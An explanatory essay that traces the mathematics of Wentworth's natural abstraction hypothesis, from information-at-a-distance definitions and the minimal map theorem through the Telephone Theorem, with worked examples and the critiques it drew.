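# How the formal theory of natural abstraction changed, from information at a distance (2020) to natural latents (2025)

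## The hypothesis and the mathematics it uses

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world allows small high-level summaries, and that many different minds, human or otherwise, end up using roughly the same ones as concepts. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that do what people want), set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Since 2020 he has tried to turn it into mathematics, later together with David Lorell.

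An abstraction, in this usage, is a summary that leaves out most of the detail about a thing but can still be used to make predictions about it. *Public Static*, Wentworth's 2020 introduction, gives a street map of New York City as an example. The map omits potholes, water mains and building facades, but a driver can still use it to work out how far apart two addresses are.

A gear in a gearbox shows what would make such a summary natural and not merely handy. The gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its rotation is all one needs to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Anyone who measures the motion of one small patch of metal, and knows how far the patch lies from the axle, can work out the rotation speed and then, as *Abstractions as Redundant Information* points out, predict the motion of many other patches. But nobody can recover a single atom's velocity from measurements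 on the far side of the gear, because an iron atom at room temperature jitters at hundreds of metres a second in a constantly changing direction. Two engineers who examine different teeth will therefore agree about the rotation speed, but neither will learn anything about the jitter of the atoms in the other's tooth.

### Three claims about the world and one question of definition

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims and proposed a kind of experiment for each. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. His informal evidence is that science works. Billions of variables could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a hill, yet experimenters get consistent speeds by controlling perhaps a dozen. To test the claim, one would simulate something realistic in low-level detail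 and compute how much information reaches distant parts. The second claim, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language, so the same simulation should yield objects that a person recognises. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive systems learn approximately the same summaries. To test this, one would train a predictor in an environment whose abstractions are already known and look for them inside the predictor.

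Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He described convergence as more mathematical and said that theorems should ideally settle it, though he was not yet sure what they should state. But convergence is still a claim about actual minds, so an experiment could show it to be false.

Before anyone can measure the size of a simulated gear's summary, someone has to define exactly what counts as a summary, and no experiment can supply that definition. From here on, "formalism" means a mathematical definition of abstraction together with the theorems proved from it. *Natural Abstractions*, a critique that Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published in March 2023, explicitly separated the hypothesis from the formalism. They kept the name Natural Abstraction Hypothesis for the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and used Redundant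 Information Hypothesis for one particular mathematical description of those abstractions.

The hypothesis could be true even if a given definition misses the concepts that minds share, and a definition could support correct theorems but pick out quantities that people don't use in their thinking. The hypothesis has barely changed since 2021, while Wentworth has replaced the formalism several times. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he says that a good definition should classify a water bottle as an abstraction. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, but six numbers fix its position and orientation, and an open lid adds a few more. The definition should also cover purely mathematical notions such as mutual information, and it should have the properties that people intuitively expect of abstractions.

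In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) regard convergence as the default outcome in practice. As evidence, they cite the fact that language works, the human-readable structure that researchers find inside neural networks, and the success of grafting parts of one network onto another. The argument about language starts from the number of ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples, which is 2^(2^1,000,000). A learner with no prior leaning would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one. Babies need one or two, so they must start with a short list of candidate concepts, and Wentworth's explanation is that the list consists of natural abstractions. The argument does establish that human learners share a strong leaning, but not whether that leaning reflects the world or the human brain. Neural networks are better evidence on that question, though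 many of them learn from pictures and text that humans produced.

Wentworth argues that competence alone does not guarantee convergence, because a system could scramble its inputs, unscramble its outputs, and behave perfectly with nothing recognisable in between. He expects the shared structure to come from an additional pressure towards strategies that still work when the data change a little.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on natural abstraction, and it names Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat alongside Wentworth and Lorell. These researchers care about it because human values mostly concern things like trees, cars and other people rather than quantum fields. If an AI system represents the same objects and people that we do, we can much more easily tell it what we want and inspect it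 to find out what it is thinking about.

### The tools from probability and information theory

All the formalisms use the same few ideas, most of them standard, and measure uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average number of bits needed to specify its value. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, once Y is known.

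Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a messenger reports the result. The report carries one bit about the toss if the messenger is always right, 0.53 bits if the messenger is wrong one time in ten, and none if the messenger reports a different coin. This quantity is the mutual information between the report and the toss, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

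Two variables are conditionally independent, given a third, if they carry no information about each other for someone who already knows the third. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with repeated rolls of a die of unknown bias. Someone who sees forty sixes in the first hundred rolls will expect more sixes in the next hundred, so the rolls are informative about one another. Once that person knows the bias, earlier rolls are no further help. With Λ for the bias and X₁ and X₂ for two rolls, the condition reads

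P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

or equally I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. Learning a third variable can also create dependence where there was none. Two separate coin tosses are independent until someone announces whether they match.

A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The standard example is a whispered message passed down a line of people, where the third person hears only the second. The notation X → Y → Z means that P(X,Y,Z) = P(X) · P(Y|X) · P(Z|Y). Wentworth and Lorell draw larger diagrams of the same kind. They warn that a diagram means only that the probabilities factor as drawn. There may be no dependence between the variables an arrow connects, so even three independent variables satisfy X → Y → Z.

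A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it independent of what lies outside. The full history of a sealed room's walls, floor and ceiling comes close to being one, since what happens inside can affect the outside only through them. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth defines "far away" using a sequence of nested Markov blankets, so that distance is the number of blankets crossed rather than a physical length. Because physical influences travel locally, each blanket screens off what lies inside it from everything further out, and the blankets, taken in order, form a Markov chain.

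A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about the quantity to be predicted. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads in a thousand flips is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds no information about the bias. Recording the flips can take a thousand bits, but the count needs at most ten. If Θ is the bias, X the flips and T(X) the count, sufficiency means that I(T(X);Θ) = I(X;Θ), which can also be written X → T(X) → Θ.

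The die's bias is also a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain the observed data. The problem about concepts arises in the mathematics because two models can make all the same predictions with different latents. One statistician may explain the rolls by the bias, and another by the bias together with the result of an unrelated coin toss that nobody sees, yet their forecasts will be identical. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy famous, and in their 2025 paper Wentworth and Lorell try to identify which latents are not subject to it.

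In a real gear or a real gas, independence conditions hold only approximately, so the theory needs a score for how badly one fails. Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a one-sided measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

One can read the divergence as the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes drawn from P with a code designed for Q. Swapping P and Q can change its value. For example, the divergence is one bit if a coin always lands heads and the model gives heads and tails equal probability, but infinite if the coin is fair and the model gives tails zero probability.

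The score of a condition is D(P‖Q), where P is the true joint distribution and Q is the distribution that would hold if the diagram were exactly right. P satisfies the diagram to within ε when this score is at most ε. For the condition that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, the score is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information that the two parts still share after Λ is known. If two fair coins always land the same way, the score is one bit when Λ is independent of them and zero when Λ is the face they show.

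The same device can express that one variable, X, determines another, Y. Wentworth and Lorell write this as Y ← X → Y, which means that Y is independent of itself given X. A variable can be independent of itself only if it has no remaining uncertainty, so the diagram holds exactly when Y is a function of X. Otherwise, the score equals H(Y|X).

### Why processing cannot add information

One inequality connects these ideas to the gear. If X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then

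I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph may make a face easier to see, but the sharpened picture cannot contain more information about the person than the blurred one did (the software's general knowledge of faces was there before the photograph). The proof takes two lines. One can split the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in two ways:

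I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

In a Markov chain X → Y → Z, Z gives no further information about X once Y is known, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. The chain rule for mutual information then gives I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Since mutual information is never negative, I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y). The two are equal exactly when I(X;Y|Z) is zero. If Z is computed from Y, this is the condition for Z to be a sufficient statistic of Y with respect to X.

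If each messenger in a line errs one time in ten, the first report carries 0.53 bits about the coin, the second 0.32 and the third 0.20. Perfect messengers would lose nothing, however long the line. The inequality allows both cases because it rules out gains in information but doesn't set the rate of loss. The layers of metal between one side of a gear and the other behave like such a line. The rotation speed passes through them almost intact because the metal is rigid, while information about any one atom's jitter is garbled by neighbouring atoms within a short distance.

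### The formalisms in order

- 2020: abstraction as information at a distance, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, and related posts; the abstract summary of a system is whatever still helps to predict parts far away from it.
- 31 August 2021: the Telephone Theorem, on what information lasts through an endless sequence of Markov blankets.
- 2021 to 2023: the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which connects small sufficient statistics with exponential families (distributions, such as the normal, whose log-probability is a sum of features of the data weighted by functions of the parameters).
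- 2022: abstraction as redundant information, meaning what survives when one repeatedly discards a variable and redraws it given the others.
- Late 2022: minimal latents, the smallest latent variables that make the parts of a system independent.
- 2023 to 2024: natural latents, which make the parts independent and which one can also estimate from the parts separately.
- 2024: deterministic natural latents, in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, where the observed parts leave almost no uncertainty about the latent.
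- 22 August 2025: an attempted proof that approximate noisy natural latents imply approximate deterministic ones, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*; one step turned out to be invalid, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it.
- 4 September 2025: Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on when one agent's latents are guaranteed to be a function of another's.
- October 2025: a theorem about resampled latents that measures error by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of the KL divergence.
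- 11 August 2026: a replacement for the proof of August 2025, checked by computer.

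## Abstraction as information relevant far away, 2020 to early 2021

Wentworth's earliest definition, in the late 2019 post *What is Abstraction?*, was based on questions rather than distance. One takes a detailed model of a system, chooses a set of questions about it, and keeps exactly the information relevant to the answers. For an ideal gas, the detailed model lists every molecule and the questions concern pressure, volume and temperature, so a few bulk quantities are enough. But Wentworth saw that this definition was too easy to satisfy, because with no limit on the choice of questions, anything can count as an abstract model of anything else. For example, a restaurant's menu would be an abstraction of its building for someone who asks only what a menu can reveal about a building.

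Wentworth therefore looked for large sets of questions that all need roughly the same information. He called these natural abstractions and considered them a property of the system, regardless of who asks the questions. A reader countered with the example of two friends who want to collect DNA strings whose MD5 hash is a prime number (MD5 scrambles any text into a number). The friends would find a word for such strings useful, and so might a detective who knew nothing else about a suspect's DNA. Wentworth accepted the example but thought it mattered less than it seemed, because the ordinary four-letter spelling of DNA serves a far wider range of goals. He still had no way to tell in advance which questions a given summary could answer.

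### Distance and noise

In 2020 he replaced the choice of questions with a choice of place. Picture a system as a network of variables, most of them hidden from the observer, in which each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours. Two variables are far apart when many layers of hidden variables lie between them. Each layer adds noise, and the noise garbles most of the detail on its way through. The abstraction of a part X is whatever information about X survives to the distant parts Y. In symbols, a function f(X) is an abstract summary of X if

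P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X)

for every Y outside the neighbourhood of X. Someone who knows only f(X) then predicts Y exactly as well as someone who knows X in full.

For example, one transistor on a chip might be at 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 or 0.99 volts with equal probability. A transistor on the opposite side of the chip then ends up "high" with probability 0.01 if that voltage was one of the two low ones, and with probability 0.99 if it was one of the two high ones. Recording the exact voltage takes two bits, but predicting the distant transistor requires only one, the logical 0 or 1, because 0.01 and 0.02 volts lead to the same prediction, as do 0.98 and 0.99. The exact voltage and the logical value each carry 0.92 bits of information about the distant transistor. Wentworth estimates that the exact voltages in a processor's arithmetic circuits stop mattering a few microns away.

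The engineer doesn't need to know the voltages of neighbouring wires either, and averages over their likely values. Wentworth considered keeping all the information that could matter in some circumstance, but decided that averaging over the neighbourhood matched how people use abstractions.

Wentworth also wanted summaries that people could use to plan. Someone driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can decide to reach the highway by noon and work out the streets later, provided that every way of reaching it by noon has the same consequences in Los Angeles. He wrote this as a separate condition on interventions, requiring that any two ways of setting X that share the same f(X) have the same distant effects. He thought the strictest form was too strong for much of physics. The equations of fluid dynamics fail if someone pushes all the molecules in a small cell into one corner, even though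 the cell still holds the same number of molecules. In a weaker version, the intervention sets the summary and draws the low-level details at random from the states compatible with it.

One can apply the definition to many parts at once. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are far apart, with summaries f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Once f₁(X₁) is known, X₁ has nothing more to add about X₂. Learning f₂(X₂) as well cannot reopen the connection, because f₂(X₂) depends on X₂ alone. So the two parts are independent given their summaries, and for any number of parts, no two of them close together,

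P(X₁, …, Xₙ | f₁, …, fₙ) = P(X₁ | f₁) · … · P(Xₙ | fₙ)

Wentworth found this form the most useful starting point for his own thinking. Programmers call the same principle encapsulation, where the rest of a program uses a component through its interface and does not depend on its internals.

### The smallest summary that loses nothing

The condition on f(X) allows f(X) = X, which leaves nothing out. An abstraction requires the smallest f that satisfies the condition, which Wentworth identified using what he called the minimal map theorem. The simplest case concerns a yes-or-no question q and some data X. The probability P(q|X), treated as a number computed from X, keeps everything the data reveal about q. It can also be computed from any other summary that does so, which makes it the smallest such summary.

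To see why nothing is lost, imagine an analyst who works late on a giant pile of data, arrives at a probability of 0.7, and wakes to find that the computer has lost the data. The analyst remembers the 0.7 and should still assign q a probability of 0.7. Among all the data sets that would have led to that number, weighted by their probabilities, q holds 70 percent of the time. The uncertainty about q is therefore the same given the number as given the data:

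H(q | P(q|X)) = H(q | X)

Subtracting both sides from H(q) shows that the number and the data carry the same mutual information with q.

For the other half, let g(X) be any summary with I(q; g(X)) = I(q; X). This is the equality case of the data processing inequality, so X gives no further information about q once g(X) is known, and P(q|g(X)) = P(q|X). P(q|X) is therefore a function of g(X), so g(X) has at least as much entropy as P(q|X).

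For an abstraction, the far-away variables Y take the place of q, and the single probability becomes a distribution, P(Y|X). Two states of X get the same label exactly when they give the same distribution over Y. The labels are conventions, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the chip example, the abstraction consists of two predictions about the distant transistor, and "0" and "1" are names for them. So the natural type of an abstraction (the kind of mathematical object it is) is the conditional distribution of the far-away variables.

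P(q|X) depends on the prior probability of q, which does not come from the data, so two observers with different priors will compute different values. They will still sort the data into the same groups if they agree on how likely each data set is when q is true and when it is false, because changing the prior multiplies the odds on q by the same factor for every data set.

Much of this mathematics was already familiar. Statisticians would recognise P(Y|X) as a minimal sufficient statistic. A comment under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points to earlier work by Jim Crutchfield, who grouped the histories of a dynamical system by how they constrain its future and obtained an optimal compressed description. Wentworth extended the construction from time to distance of any kind, including distance in space or along a chain of causes.

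The smallest summary need not be small, but Wentworth expected that it usually would be, because noise destroys some information much faster than other information. Suppose ten people each toss a fair coin, and Z records whether the number of heads is odd. An observer who sees all ten coins knows Z, but one who misses even a single coin knows nothing about it. By contrast, a network of earthquake sensors still detects a quake when one sensor fails. Wentworth called the kind of information in the coin example distributed information. It is in the relationship between variables and not in any one of them. He measured it as the KL divergence between the correct prediction and the prediction one gets by treating each variable as separate evidence. He proved that hiding more variables from the observer never increases it on average, but he did not show how fast it falls.

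He sketched an argument that if distributed information vanished altogether, variables that depend on one another would all share the same information, and anything else would be private to a single variable. As a quick check, he simulated 1,000 normally distributed variables, each a random mixture of a few others plus noise, and examined 100 of them. When the connections were strong enough, a single common factor accounted for about 98.9 percent of the correlations. When they were weak, the variables were nearly independent, and the change between the two cases was abrupt. The result agrees with the sketch but is weak support, since each variable was a single number and had little room for anything between the two extremes.

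### The correspondence theorem

An abstraction is not much use if the next scientific theory has no place for it. Physicists expect a new theory to reproduce the old one wherever the old one predicted well, as quantum mechanics reproduces Newton's laws for large bodies. They call this the correspondence principle. In 2020, Wentworth worked on what he called a correspondence theorem to support this principle.

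One exact version needs only the tools of the previous section. Suppose that two separate parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, each fix the same quantity g. For example, one can read a gas's temperature off either half of the container. Now suppose a new theory makes the same predictions about the data and explains the dependence between the halves by a latent variable Λ of its own, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Functions of independent variables are also independent. The temperature from the left half is therefore independent of the temperature from the right half, given Λ. But these are the same number, so g is independent of itself given Λ, and therefore

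H(g | Λ) = 0

The new theory's latent determines the temperature, whatever else it contains. The argument's weak point is its premise that each half of the gas determines g exactly. Two halves of a real gas differ slightly in average energy, and they agree exactly only as the number of molecules goes to infinity.

### The plan of April 2021

On 6 April 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth set out a project of at least six months to make the hypothesis testable, funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. His ultimate aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would take in an environment, find its abstractions and report them in a standard format. He planned to start with the simulations and trained predictors he had proposed for the three claims, and to use their results to work out which theorems to prove. The final test would be whether the thermometer,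 when run on the real world, returned objects that people recognise.

Every stage required computing P(Y|X) for distant parts of a large system. Computing it directly means summing over every possible state of all the noisy variables in between, which is a #P-complete problem. Problems in this class ask for the number of solutions, which is generally harder than finding one. The answer is also too large to write down. In Wentworth's example of a chair, the abstraction is a distribution over the states of many small patches of wood given the states of patches elsewhere. With a hundred patches and ten possible states per patch, a full table needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries for each state of the other patches. Human brains can think about chairs, so he concluded that a more compact representation must exist.

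*Computing Natural Abstractions*, also from April 2021, begins with the case that computers can handle, in which each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it plus independent Gaussian noise. Wentworth expected this to be a good approximation for smooth systems with little noise, such as a solid object whose molecules jostle one another elastically. His network had 50,000 variables, spread over a plane so that most pairs lay many steps apart. He picked out neighbourhoods of a little over a hundred variables and computed the covariances between the variables in one neighbourhood and those in another.

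In a Gaussian system, the rank of that table is the number of variables the summary needs. Wentworth estimated it with a singular value decomposition, which splits the table into separate channels and ranks them by strength. For neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables, the strongest channels had values of about 600,000, 122, 0.19 and 0.001. He attributed values of 0.001 and below to rounding error, which left three channels (a more cautious cut-off allowed seven). He then compared the first neighbourhood with a third and again found about three channels. The two strongest matched the two strongest from the first comparison, with correlations of about 0.996. The same small summary therefore worked for both distant neighbourhoods, as the hypothesis predicted.

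Wentworth tested whether the method had merely found the edge of the neighbourhood, whose variables form a Markov blanket and so always suffice as a summary. As he enlarged the neighbourhood step by step, the number of boundary variables grew while the size of the summary stayed flat. He also tried a random network in which all variables are within a few steps of each other. There the summaries grew to ten or twelve variables and matched only some of the time, as one would expect if the abstraction comes from distance.

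The experiment showed that small, shared summaries can arise without anyone designing them in, but it showed this only for an artificial world where every influence is linear. Wentworth set the connection strengths at the border between two uninteresting regimes, one where noise erases everything and one where a single factor dominates. He reasoned that a system that abstracts well at the border should abstract well anywhere.

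### Chaos

Wentworth planned to reach more complicated systems by treating each small region of their behaviour as approximately linear. In September 2021, in the project update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that the plan had failed because of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until almost everything is unpredictable. If billiard balls bounce around a box without friction, a minute error in one ball's angle soon makes every position unpredictable, while the total energy and the number of balls stay the same. Wentworth believed that natural abstractions are largely the information that chaos does not wipe out, so his tool had to identify that information.

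A linear approximation covers only a small region around one state. A chaotic system leaves any such region and later returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, without ever repeating exactly. Whether the system is chaotic depends on that long loop, which lies outside the region. The approximation can be used to measure how quickly nearby trajectories separate within the region, but not which information will survive the whole loop. Wentworth called the approach "a nonstarter", gave up hope of a quick exchange between experiment and theory, and went back to theory.

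One reader thought Wentworth had conceded too much, since many useful systems are not chaotic and linear systems with feedback loops offered an intermediate step. That step might have allowed some experiments to continue, but it would not have covered systems like gases or weather, which he regarded as central examples of abstraction.

In a chaotic system without noise, everything except the conserved quantities eventually behaves as if it were random. Wentworth also asked what the equivalent would be in a noisy system. He found that information passes from one part to another without loss only when a deterministic constraint carries it, meaning that some quantity is exactly equal in both parts. The correspondence theorem relies on the same kind of exact agreement. He wanted results about probabilistic systems, so he decided that this one was "clearly a dead end" and dropped it, though he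 later recovered it.

Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, Wentworth realized that mutual information can never increase from one blanket to the next, so it must approach a limit where no more is lost. He had earlier abandoned the condition that no information is lost, but it now applied to noisy systems too, provided the sequence of blankets was long enough. This idea became the Telephone Theorem.

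### What the definition left open

Whoever applies the 2020 definition decides where "nearby" ends. Wentworth allowed the neighbourhood to be a region of space, a stretch of time or a Markov blanket. For a single atom in a gear, this choice determines what the abstraction includes. If the neighbourhood contains only the atom, the abstraction includes the atom's jitter, because the jitter affects the atoms next to it. If the neighbourhood extends a millimetre, only the rotation is left. If it includes the whole gearbox and everything the gearbox drives, almost nothing is left.

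Which information counts as a natural abstraction also depends on what else the world contains. Wentworth gave the example of a tree, whose genetic sequence helps to predict other trees of the same kind, so a tree-like sequence can be a natural abstraction. If the earth were destroyed and only one tree remained, much of that sequence would not help to predict anything far away.

The size of the summary was also unsettled, because the condition on f(X) is an exact equality. If some detail of X shifts the prediction about Y by one part in a billion, f(X) has to include it. A reader of the April plan expected extra summary variables to bring smaller and smaller gains in prediction that never reached zero. Wentworth could blame the faint channels in the linear experiment on rounding error, but in a physical system some of them would be real, and the definition sets no threshold below which a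 channel can be ignored.

Knowing that an abstraction is a conditional distribution P(Y|X) does not help anyone write down the distribution for a chair, because P(Y|X) can take any form. Wentworth looked for a compact form in statistical mechanics, where physicists already describe chaotic systems by a few conserved quantities and the exponential-family distributions built from them.

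## The Telephone Theorem of 2021

In the game Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and the last player says aloud what they heard. The words are usually unrecognisable by then, though the last player can often still guess how long the original message was. *The Telephone Theorem*, which Wentworth posted on 31 August 2021, models the whole physical world on this game. His 2020 definition had left him with a distribution, P(Y|X), that nobody could compute or even write down for an object like a chair. The theorem suggested that he could ignore most of this distribution, because only one kind of information travels far.

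One of his examples is a toaster whose temperature someone tries to measure from across the room. The toaster's state is the original message, M₀. The layers of air around it are nested Markov blankets, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and each affects the next. Unpredictable draughts make the measurement less accurate. The air is also cooler further out, but anyone who knows how temperature falls with distance can correct for that. The layers can also be moments in time, as in a closed box of gas, where each layer is a snapshot of all the molecules. Collisions soon scramble the positions and velocities, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same from one snapshot to the next.

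Wentworth called this kind of link between layers a deterministic constraint. One can compute the quantity from either of two neighbouring layers and get the same answer:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

He claimed that, as the number of layers grows without limit, the only information about the original message that gets through is the information in such constraints.

Chan, Lang and Jenner supplied an exact statement and a full proof in March 2023, with *Natural Abstractions*. Take any Markov chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … whose variables are discrete or have a probability density. Then there are functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … with two properties:

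- Sufficiency: P(X₀ | Xₜ) = P(X₀ | fₜ(Xₜ)) at every layer t, so fₜ(Xₜ) keeps everything the layer reveals about the original message.
- Convergence: as t grows, fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability to a random variable f∞, which means that the chance of a gap between them larger than any fixed size goes to zero.

One can take fₜ(Xₜ) to be the distribution P(X₀|Xₜ), which is the prediction an ideal reasoner would make about the original message given layer t.

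### Why the layers come to agree

Sufficiency follows from applying Wentworth's 2020 result to each layer in turn. This is the result illustrated by the analyst who lost the data but remembered the 0.7.

Convergence starts from the data processing inequality, by which information about X₀ can never increase along the chain:

I(X₀;X₁) ≥ I(X₀;X₂) ≥ I(X₀;X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that starts finite, never rises and cannot drop below zero must converge to a limit. So for any amount, such as a ten-thousandth of a bit, there is a layer after which all the remaining losses add up to less than that amount.

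The next step turns a small loss into near agreement. For a layer t and any later layer t+k, the chain rule gives the loss between them as

I(X₀;Xₜ) − I(X₀;Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀;Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ)

The right-hand side is what layer t could still add for someone who has seen layer t+k. It is also an average KL divergence, between the prediction from both layers and the prediction from the later one alone. In a Markov chain, someone who knows both layers can predict X₀ from the earlier one and ignore the other. The loss therefore equals the average of

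D( P(X₀|Xₜ) ‖ P(X₀|Xₜ₊ₖ) )

The number of bits lost between two layers is the average disagreement between the predictions made from each. If a ten-thousandth of a bit is lost, Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound, limits the average gap in the probability of any given event to 0.6 percentage points. Predictions from any two late enough layers are at least this close, and the gap shrinks to zero further along, so the predictions converge.

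If a step loses no information, the average divergence is zero, and the two predictions are identical for every pair of messages that can occur together. This equality is an exact deterministic constraint. In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Lang wrote out the case for variables with finitely many values and proved the converse, that a step loses nothing if an exact constraint carries all the information about the original. Wentworth's proof covered only exact conservation. In a comment on the post, Lang pointed out that information may approach its limit without ever reaching it, and that the text had no proof for that case. The 2023 proof covered it, and Lang marked his earlier write-up as obsolete.

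Lévy's downward theorem, a textbook result, gives a shorter proof. X₀ influences later layers only through Xₜ, so predicting X₀ from layer t gives the same result as predicting it from layer t and all later layers together. Predictions further along the chain therefore use less and less information, and the theorem guarantees that such a sequence of predictions converges. It also identifies the limit, f∞, as the best prediction of X₀ from the information that can still be recovered arbitrarily far along the chain.

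### A flipped bit and a growing pile of string

Suppose the original message is a fair bit, and each player flips the bit they receive 1 percent of the time. Each step multiplies the message's advantage over chance by 0.98, so after n steps it matches the original with probability ½ + ½ · 0.98ⁿ.

| Steps | Chance of matching the original | Information about the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.92 bits |
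| 10 | 90.9% | 0.56 bits |
| 50 | 68.2% | 0.10 bits |
| 100 | 56.6% | 0.01 bits |

After 100 steps, a player who hears a 1 should assign a 56.6 percent probability to the original being a 1, and a player who hears a 0 should assign 43.4 percent. After 101 steps, the figures are 56.5 and 43.5. Both approach 50 as the number of steps grows, so f∞ is even odds whatever the player hears, and no information about the original remains in the limit.

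Suppose the message also has a second bit, which every player copies perfectly. The message starts with two bits of information and ends with one, and f∞ is the second bit. Wentworth had this pattern in mind when he described long-range information as roughly binary. After a single step, a listener can be a little unsure or very unsure of a bit, but over a long enough line, any steady rate of error removes all information about it.

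The rate of error can also fall, as in Wentworth's other example. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They then cut two pieces to match each of those, throw the old ones away, and continue, so layer n contains 2ⁿ strings. Every cut has its own random error, with a standard deviation of, say, 1 millimetre, so no exact constraint links any layer to the next.

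Yet the original length gets through. The average length in layer n differs from the average in the layer before only by the average of 2ⁿ independent errors, which has variance σ²/2ⁿ, where σ is the standard deviation of one cut. Adding up the layers gives a total variance of

σ² · (½ + ¼ + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ² · (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

This never exceeds σ², so even an endless series of copies adds no more error to the average than cutting one string once. The tenth layer has 1,024 strings, and their average typically moves by about 0.02 millimetres in the next round.

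When a single string is repeatedly copied and discarded, the variance of the error grows without limit, and after 100 cuts the typical error is 10 millimetres. Suppose the original lengths vary with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. The single string then carries 3.3 bits about the original length after the first cut and half a bit after 100 cuts, and the information keeps falling towards zero. The doubling strings carry 3.8 bits at the first layer and never fewer than 3.3.

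Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit works by averaging independent errors, as this one does. Mathematically, that is false. Suppose the players in the bit example make errors 1 percent of the time at the first step, half a percent at the second, a quarter of a percent at the third, and so on. The bit then matches the original at least 98 percent of the time, however long the line is, without any averaging. His guess may still be right about physical systems, where it is hard to think of a process that copies more and more accurately without making more copies.

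### What Wentworth wanted it for

The main attraction was easier computation. In his September 2021 project update, Wentworth explained that using constraints avoids the enormous sum over everything that lies between two distant parts of a system. For a gear, one could take two neighbouring slices of metal and look for a quantity that has the same value in both. This requires solving equations, which is still difficult but much easier than computing the sum.

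The theorem guarantees that such quantities exist but gives little help in finding them. The function in the proof, P(X₀|Xₜ), is the distribution that was too hard to compute. One would have to look for other functions that agree between layers, and Lang said he had no idea how to do this in general. Near agreement between neighbours is also a poor test. The flipped bit matches its neighbour 99 percent of the time, so a search that allowed for a little noise would accept it, even though after a few hundred steps the bit carries almost no information about its original value. Distinguishing it from the average length of the strings requires knowing how the errors build up over many layers.

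Wentworth also revived the correspondence theorem, which he had set aside earlier that year. If distant parts share only exact constraints, then a new theory that predicts equally well has to contain those constraints. He concluded that the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one "global ontology", and that an agent's concepts, insofar as it relies on natural abstractions, are estimates of some subset of that ontology. But the correspondence proof works only when two parts of the system fix the same quantity exactly, and the string example shows that the agreement may not be exact at any finite distance. Wentworth needed an approximate version, which the 2021 post did not contain.

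### Size, exactness and distance

Wentworth's larger hope was to prove abstractability, the claim that a small summary holds whatever matters far away. He later wrote that the claim was "now basically proven" if his proofs held up, but that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Elsewhere he cited the Telephone Theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, meaning ones with relatively few numbers.

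Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in *Natural Abstractions* that the whole content of the claim was the dimension of the summary. The theorem puts no limit on that dimension. If a million-bit picture passes down a line of machines that copy it perfectly, the theorem applies, and the summary is as large as the picture. Such systems are fairly common in the physical world. A book left in a drawer keeps hundreds of thousands of letters in place from one year to the next, and each letter is a deterministic constraint, just as the energy of a gas is. Starlight is another example. When a reader remarked that it seems to cross light years in a single hop, Wentworth answered that it passes through many layers of nearly empty space, which conserve its information almost perfectly.

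There was also confusion about how exact the constraints are. The probability that fₙ(Mₙ) equals fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) need not approach one as n grows. With the strings, successive averages get closer, but the probability that they are equal is zero at every layer. Wentworth explained this in a section of the 2021 post called "The Big Loophole", but his project update three weeks later left it out and incorrectly described the constraints as quantities "exactly equal between two parts of the system".

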